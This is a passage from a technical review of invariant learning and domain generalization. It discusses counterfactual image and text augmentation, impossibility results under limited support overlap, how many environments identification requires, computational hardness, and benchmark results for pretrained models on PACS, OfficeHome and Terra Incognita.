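On Waterbirds, two of the four new backgrounds showed water and two showed land, which lowered the agreement between bird and background from 95% to 59%. Yet the full method beat GroupDRO, which used no generated images, by less than one point. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the step that compares versions of the same bird and used the new images as ordinary training data, accuracy was only 89.6%. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, the pairing seems to matter more than the extra images.

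The gains were larger on the other two datasets, where the test backgrounds did not appear in training. But neither provides clean evidence about learning from one environment, because the foxes and wolves each appeared in four recorded contexts and the cats and dogs each appeared in two. Waterbirds is a single dataset, but it includes 240 birds on the "wrong" background, and the method used labels for the backgrounds.

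*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) works without group labels. It sorts the images of each class into clusters, teaches Stable Diffusion a new word for each cluster, and generates extra images of the rare ones. These are new images rather than edits of existing ones, and the prompt supplies the label. On Waterbirds, adding generic images of each class lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 70.5%, while adding the same number of targeted images raised it to 77.5%. Also retraining the classifier's last layer on a balanced synthetic set raised it to 89.5%. Retraining the last layer without the extra training images gave 85.9%.

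The generic images failed even though they added variety. *PAPT++* (2026), which generates training images from a single environment, also warns that more variety does not necessarily make a classifier more robust. It alternates between training the classifier and generating images that are difficult for the current classifier.

Generated images can also overwhelm a small dataset. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), adding 40,000 synthetic images to a large set of real ones raised the average score across ten patient subgroups from 0.78 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding the same images to only 500 real ones made the classifier worse.

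### Classifiers trained on generated text

Results for text written by language models are less clear. In *Macro*, the edits that lowered accuracy were ones the language model Gemma3-12B wrote from a direct request. Accuracy fell by 0.8% on one dataset and 2.2% on the other. These tests used the original test sets, so they do not show whether the examples would have helped under a distribution shift.

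*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) includes a test closer to a real shift, in which classifiers trained on counterfactuals written by language models were tested on counterfactuals written or revised by people. On a topic classification dataset, accuracy generally improved in every language tested. Counterfactuals in several languages also helped more than counterfactuals in English alone. But the test is favourable, as with Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews, because the training and test examples were both edited texts. Ordinary text from a new source could differ from the training data in ways that neither set of edits covers.

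## What limits remain when good counterfactual data are available?

Correct counterfactual data can show which features are invariant, but they may not show how to label examples in which those features take values that never occurred in training. They also reflect only the labelling rule in use when the data were collected. Additional environments and large pretrained models fill some of these gaps, but each works only under certain conditions.

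### Rules that agree in training and disagree elsewhere

Suppose a method has removed every spurious feature and left two invariant ones, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The training examples with label 1 are at $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, and those with label 0 are at $(-2, -1)$ and $(-1, -2)$. Many straight lines through the origin separate the two classes. For example, the rules "label 1 if $z_1 + z_2$ is positive" and "label 1 if $z_1 + 3z_2$ is positive" both classify every training example correctly.

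A new environment produces examples at $(3, -2)$. The first rule labels them 1, because the sum is 1, while the second labels them 0, because its total is −3. Either rule could have produced the training data, so a learner has no basis for choosing between them.

Ahuja and colleagues formalize this in an impossibility theorem for linear classification. If the invariant features can take any values in new environments, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in all of them. Whatever classifier the algorithm returns, another fits the training data equally well, and a new environment could consist entirely of examples on which the two disagree.

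The theorem assumes that the training features are bounded and that the true line leaves a gap on both sides. The gap gives the line room to rotate. If the features were unbounded, even a small rotation might put a distant training point on the wrong side.

Linear regression does not have this problem. If the labels were the numbers $z_1 + 3z_2$ instead of 0 and 1, the points $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ would have labels 5 and 7. Each label would give an equation for the weights, whereas a class label gives only an inequality. The two equations determine the two weights, which then give the right answer at $(3, -2)$ or anywhere else.

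CSIB does not remove the ambiguity. If the four points are equally common, its bottleneck step chooses $z_1 + z_2$, which takes only two values and has an entropy of 1 bit. If the other rule is the true one, pushing $z_1 + z_2$ to its extremes still changes the true label, so CSIB correctly finds that these features matter and stops, but its classifier is wrong at $(3, -2)$.

More counterfactual labels could help if the learner chose differently which points to have labelled. In this example, the lines that fit the training data span about 143 degrees. Labelling a well-chosen new point rules out half of them, so ten labels would reduce the range to about 0.14 degrees. The classifier could still fail in an environment within that range, but most environments would fall outside it. However, the labeller would have to judge examples unlike any in the training set, such as an animal partway between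 a cow and a camel.

### How much overlap is enough?

Ahuja and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming support overlap. This means that the invariant features in a new environment take only values that occurred in some training environment, though the frequencies of those values can change. In the example, new data could contain the four training points in any proportions, but no other points.

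Deng and Jia use a weaker condition: every linear rule that correctly separates the invariant features in training must also do so in the new environment. This allows the point $(20, 20)$, which is far outside the training data but lies between the directions of $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. Any line through the origin with both of those points on one side also has $(20, 20)$ on that side.

The weaker condition still excludes $(3, -2)$. The safe region is two opposite wedges that cover about a fifth of the directions from the origin. A user cannot confirm that future data will stay inside them without knowing something about those data.

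Ahuja and colleagues state that ordinary training succeeds if the invariant and spurious features both keep their training supports at test time. This condition must refer to combinations of features, not to each feature separately. In Deng and Jia's counterexample, reversing the spurious feature introduces no new values, but a classifier that uses only that feature gets every label wrong.

Counterfactual edits are good at supplying combinations of features that the dataset lacks. An editor can put a cow on a beach even if every cow in the dataset is in a pasture. But swapping backgrounds does not add a new breed or a cow seen from above, so a model trained on such edits can still fail on those images.

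### The reviewer's objection

In the published review record, one reviewer for the journal *Entropy* called Deng and Jia's paper "based on a faulty premise" because it discusses failures when the invariant features do not overlap between training and test data, a situation the reviewer thought would be rare. The reviewer also argued that Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl's work on data fusion, which combines data from different populations, applied to the problem and conflicted with the paper's results.

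The paper's main counterexample does not support the first objection. In that example, the invariant feature can take the same six values in the new environment as in training, and the bottleneck methods still fail when the spurious feature reverses. CSIB addresses this failure, which missing overlap does not cause. If overlap is as common as the reviewer believes, Deng and Jia's assumption is easier to satisfy.

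The theorem requires much less than a complete absence of overlap, which the reviewer is probably right to call rare. If each of 100 independent features stays within its training range 99% of the time, only about 37% of new examples have all 100 features in range. The others may still be easy to classify, but support overlap no longer guarantees it.

Data fusion does not conflict with these results either. Bareinboim and Pearl start from a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms differ between populations, and work out which findings carry over. In a simple case, a researcher estimates a treatment's effect at each age in one population, then averages those effects using the age distribution of another. If only the second population includes people over 80, the researcher has no estimate for them. Data fusion therefore needs overlap too, unless the researcher assumes a formula for how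 the effect changes with age. It also needs the diagram, which is the kind of knowledge that CSIB gets from its labeller.

### Changes that edits of known features miss

The relation between the invariant features and the label may change between environments. Suppose one clinic diagnoses high blood pressure from a reading of 140 and another from 130. If a patient with a reading of 150 had a reading of 135 instead, the diagnosis would change at the first clinic but not at the second. Counterfactual labels from the first clinic therefore teach a model the wrong rule for the second, even if every label is accurate for the first.

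Deng and Jia exclude this case by definition, since they allow only environments with the same labelling rule. Data from both clinics would at least show that patients with readings from 130 to 139 get different diagnoses, but would not show the threshold at a third clinic. To learn that threshold, the designer needs labels or written rules from the third clinic.

Edits also leave in place spurious features that nobody thought to change, and the earlier experiments with cars showed that editing one such feature can increase a model's reliance on another. With additional environments, researchers do not have to name every feature in advance. Comparing photographs from two countries can expose differences in background, lighting and camera angle at once. But if photographers in both countries use the same camera and its settings predict the label, the comparison will not expose this spurious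 relationship.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point about their separation parameter, which measures how much environments differ. This parameter can be large because one spurious feature changes a lot, while other spurious directions hardly change.

### How many environments would replace the edits?

The number of environments required depends heavily on the assumptions. Deng and Jia's synthetic problems have ten input dimensions, five of them spurious. For an input of that size, the linear regression guarantee for IRM, as Ahuja and colleagues give it, requires more than 20 sufficiently different environments. Zhou and colleagues' general condition for their linear Gaussian model requires at least six, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. CSIB needs one environment and at most 20 counterfactual labels. These guarantees cover different problems, so the numbers are not directly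 comparable, but if someone can provide the labels, collecting them takes less effort than collecting more environments.

Zhang and colleagues also require environments to differ in certain ways, with conditions on both the true causes of the label and the spurious features. If a model leaves out some of the causes, the omitted causes' combined contribution to the label must have a different mean or variance in at least two environments. Otherwise, the smaller set of features can look invariant too.

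A result from May 2026 requires far fewer environments. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* proves that a base environment and two auxiliary ones can determine the causal graph and all counterfactuals, regardless of the number of variables. The method compares how steeply the log-density of the data rises or falls as each variable changes.

A small example shows why two auxiliary environments help. Let $X_1 = N_1$ and $X_2 = X_1 + N_2$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent Gaussian noise terms. Both have variance 1 in the base environment. Their variances are 2 and 4 in the first auxiliary environment, and 4 and 2 in the second.

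1. For each variable, subtract the slope of the log-density in each auxiliary environment from the slope in the base environment. This cancels a term that depends only on the unchanged mechanism.
2. Divide the first difference by the second. For a variable with no effects, this also cancels the remaining factor that depends on the mechanism.
3. Check whether the ratio is independent of the other variables. For $X_2$, the ratio is 1.5 at every point, so it is. For $X_1$, the ratio varies with both noise terms, from 0.67 when $N_2 = 0$ to 1.5 when $N_1 = 0$.

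The test therefore identifies $X_2$ as the effect, although data from the base environment alone would fit either direction equally well. With more variables, the method removes the one it has identified and repeats the process.

The theorem requires a causal graph without cycles or hidden common causes, and data without selection bias. The function from noise to data must be smooth and invertible, and every noise term must shift between environments. The proof also excludes cases where causal effects happen to cancel out. In simulations with three environments, the method's error in ordering the variables was about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with 20, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Methods that used only one environment did no better than random ordering.

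This makes environments an attractive alternative to edits for tables of continuous measurements, because the fitted model could then produce the counterfactuals itself. The approach is poorly suited to labelled photographs, because pixels are not the causal variables and a yes-or-no label cannot be a smooth, invertible function of continuous noise. The theorem also requires the label's own noise to shift, whereas Deng and Jia require it to stay the same.

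### When the answer exists but is hard to find

Even with enough environments to identify the invariant features, a computer may not be able to find them in a reasonable time. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues constructed problems that an exhaustive search can solve but no fast algorithm can, unless a particular hardness assumption is false. That assumption resembles standard ones about finding hidden patterns, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows from them.

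These problems are hard because the label depends on one combination of a few coordinates, hidden among a great many. The spurious feature is a single number whose link to the label visibly differs between two environments, and deleting it leaves the search for that combination as hard as before. Neither more environments of the same kind nor label-preserving edits of the spurious feature would remove this difficulty.

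Counterfactual labels could get around this problem. If a labeller can say whether the label would change when one coordinate moves to either extreme and everything else stays fixed, the learner can test the coordinates one at a time. That takes at most one pair of labels per coordinate, provided a large enough change in any relevant coordinate affects the label. For an image with a million pixels, however, the labeller might have to provide up to a million pairs of labels, each for a strange change to a single pixel.

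The hardness result concerns the worst case, and many real problems may be easier. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with 20 features, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. Increasing the separation between environments from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of invariant features found from 20% to 100%, while using ten times as many examples raised it from 70% to 100%. It therefore makes sense to look for unusual environments before collecting more data from familiar ones.

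The evidence from photographs is less direct. Ordinary training on Waterbirds reached 68% accuracy on the worst group in the "low diversity" setting and 84% in the "high diversity" setting. But the "high diversity" setting also had a weaker link between birds and backgrounds, which would help any method.

### Results with one labelled environment

Single domain generalization means training a model on one labelled environment and testing it on others. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) describes a typical setup, in which a model is trained on the photographs in PACS and tested on its paintings, cartoons and sketches. The score is average accuracy, so a model can do well overall and still fail badly in one style.

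These benchmarks test something different from colour MNIST. If all the training images are photographs, style cannot predict the label within the training set, so a model would not learn to use it as a shortcut. Sketches are difficult largely because they show familiar objects in a form absent from the training images.

Recent methods improve on ordinary training (ERM), but not by enough to replace data from the test environment. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* tested models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. On a benchmark with three environments, ERM averaged 51.3% when trained on one and tested on another. The best of eight specialized methods averaged 57.0%, and a model trained in the test environment averaged 71.1%. The best method closed less than a third of the gap between ERM and that model. On one of the six train-test pairs,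 seven of the eight methods did worse than ERM.

Some methods designed for one labelled environment also help when there are several. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) introduces PAPT, which generates extra training images with a pretrained text-to-image model. With several training environments, PAPT was 3.5 points more accurate than ERM on VLCS and 6.4 points more accurate on Terra Incognita, a set of wild animal photographs taken by automatic cameras at four locations.

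More environments do not necessarily make invariance methods better than ordinary training (ERM). *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) collects results on PACS with three training styles, where ERM averages 85.5%, GroupDRO 84.4% and IRM 83.5%. IRM does worst on sketches, where it scores 76.1% and ERM scores 79.3%.

### Does pretraining count as one environment?

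Large pretrained models make a much bigger difference, at least in tests with several labelled environments. The OfficeHome dataset has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. ERM averages 66.5% accuracy on it when trained on three styles. InternVL3-2B, a small model that handles images and text, reached 89.2% after fine-tuning on labels from three styles, according to *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026).

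The next table compares ERM with larger pretrained models. The ERM results come from *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, and the others from *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization*. CLIP learned to match images with captions. RD-MLDG trains a model on explanations as well as labels.

| Model | Labelled environments used | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita |
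|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (ResNet-50) | Three | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% |
| CLIP | None | 96.2% | 82.0% | 33.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | None | 96.3% | 85.1% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4o | None | 97.8% | 90.1% | 60.5% |
| InternVL3-8B with RD-MLDG | Three | 98.1% | 91.7% | 70.7% |

CLIP beats ERM by 11 points on PACS without using any labelled PACS images, but loses by 13 on Terra Incognita, probably because the web has many captioned cartoons and sketches but far fewer grainy night photographs of half-hidden animals. Labels from the task help most where pretraining seems to have covered the least. Fine-tuning InternVL3-8B on labels alone raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 66.7% on Terra Incognita, but only from 85.1% to 89.4% on OfficeHome. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better than its results in the table.

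Someone could fine-tune a model like this on a single labelled environment, but its pretraining images came from many places and styles, so success on sketches would not be evidence that a learner can generalize from photographs alone. Even the ERM results usually come from a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

A web collection can still formally be a single environment. If nobody records where each image came from, the sources form one pooled distribution, which does not identify the invariant features on its own. Captions often include details about the style or background, so they may supply some of the missing information and could then serve the same purpose as the auxiliary variable in ZIN.

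Pretraining most clearly helps with support, the range of inputs the data cover. A model already trained on sketches of cows does not have to extrapolate to them from photographs. Pretraining also helps methods that generate images from a single labelled environment. *PAPT++* bounds the error in a new environment, and one term of the bound depends on how well the images the generator can produce cover that environment. A text-to-image model can cover many styles because its training data included them.
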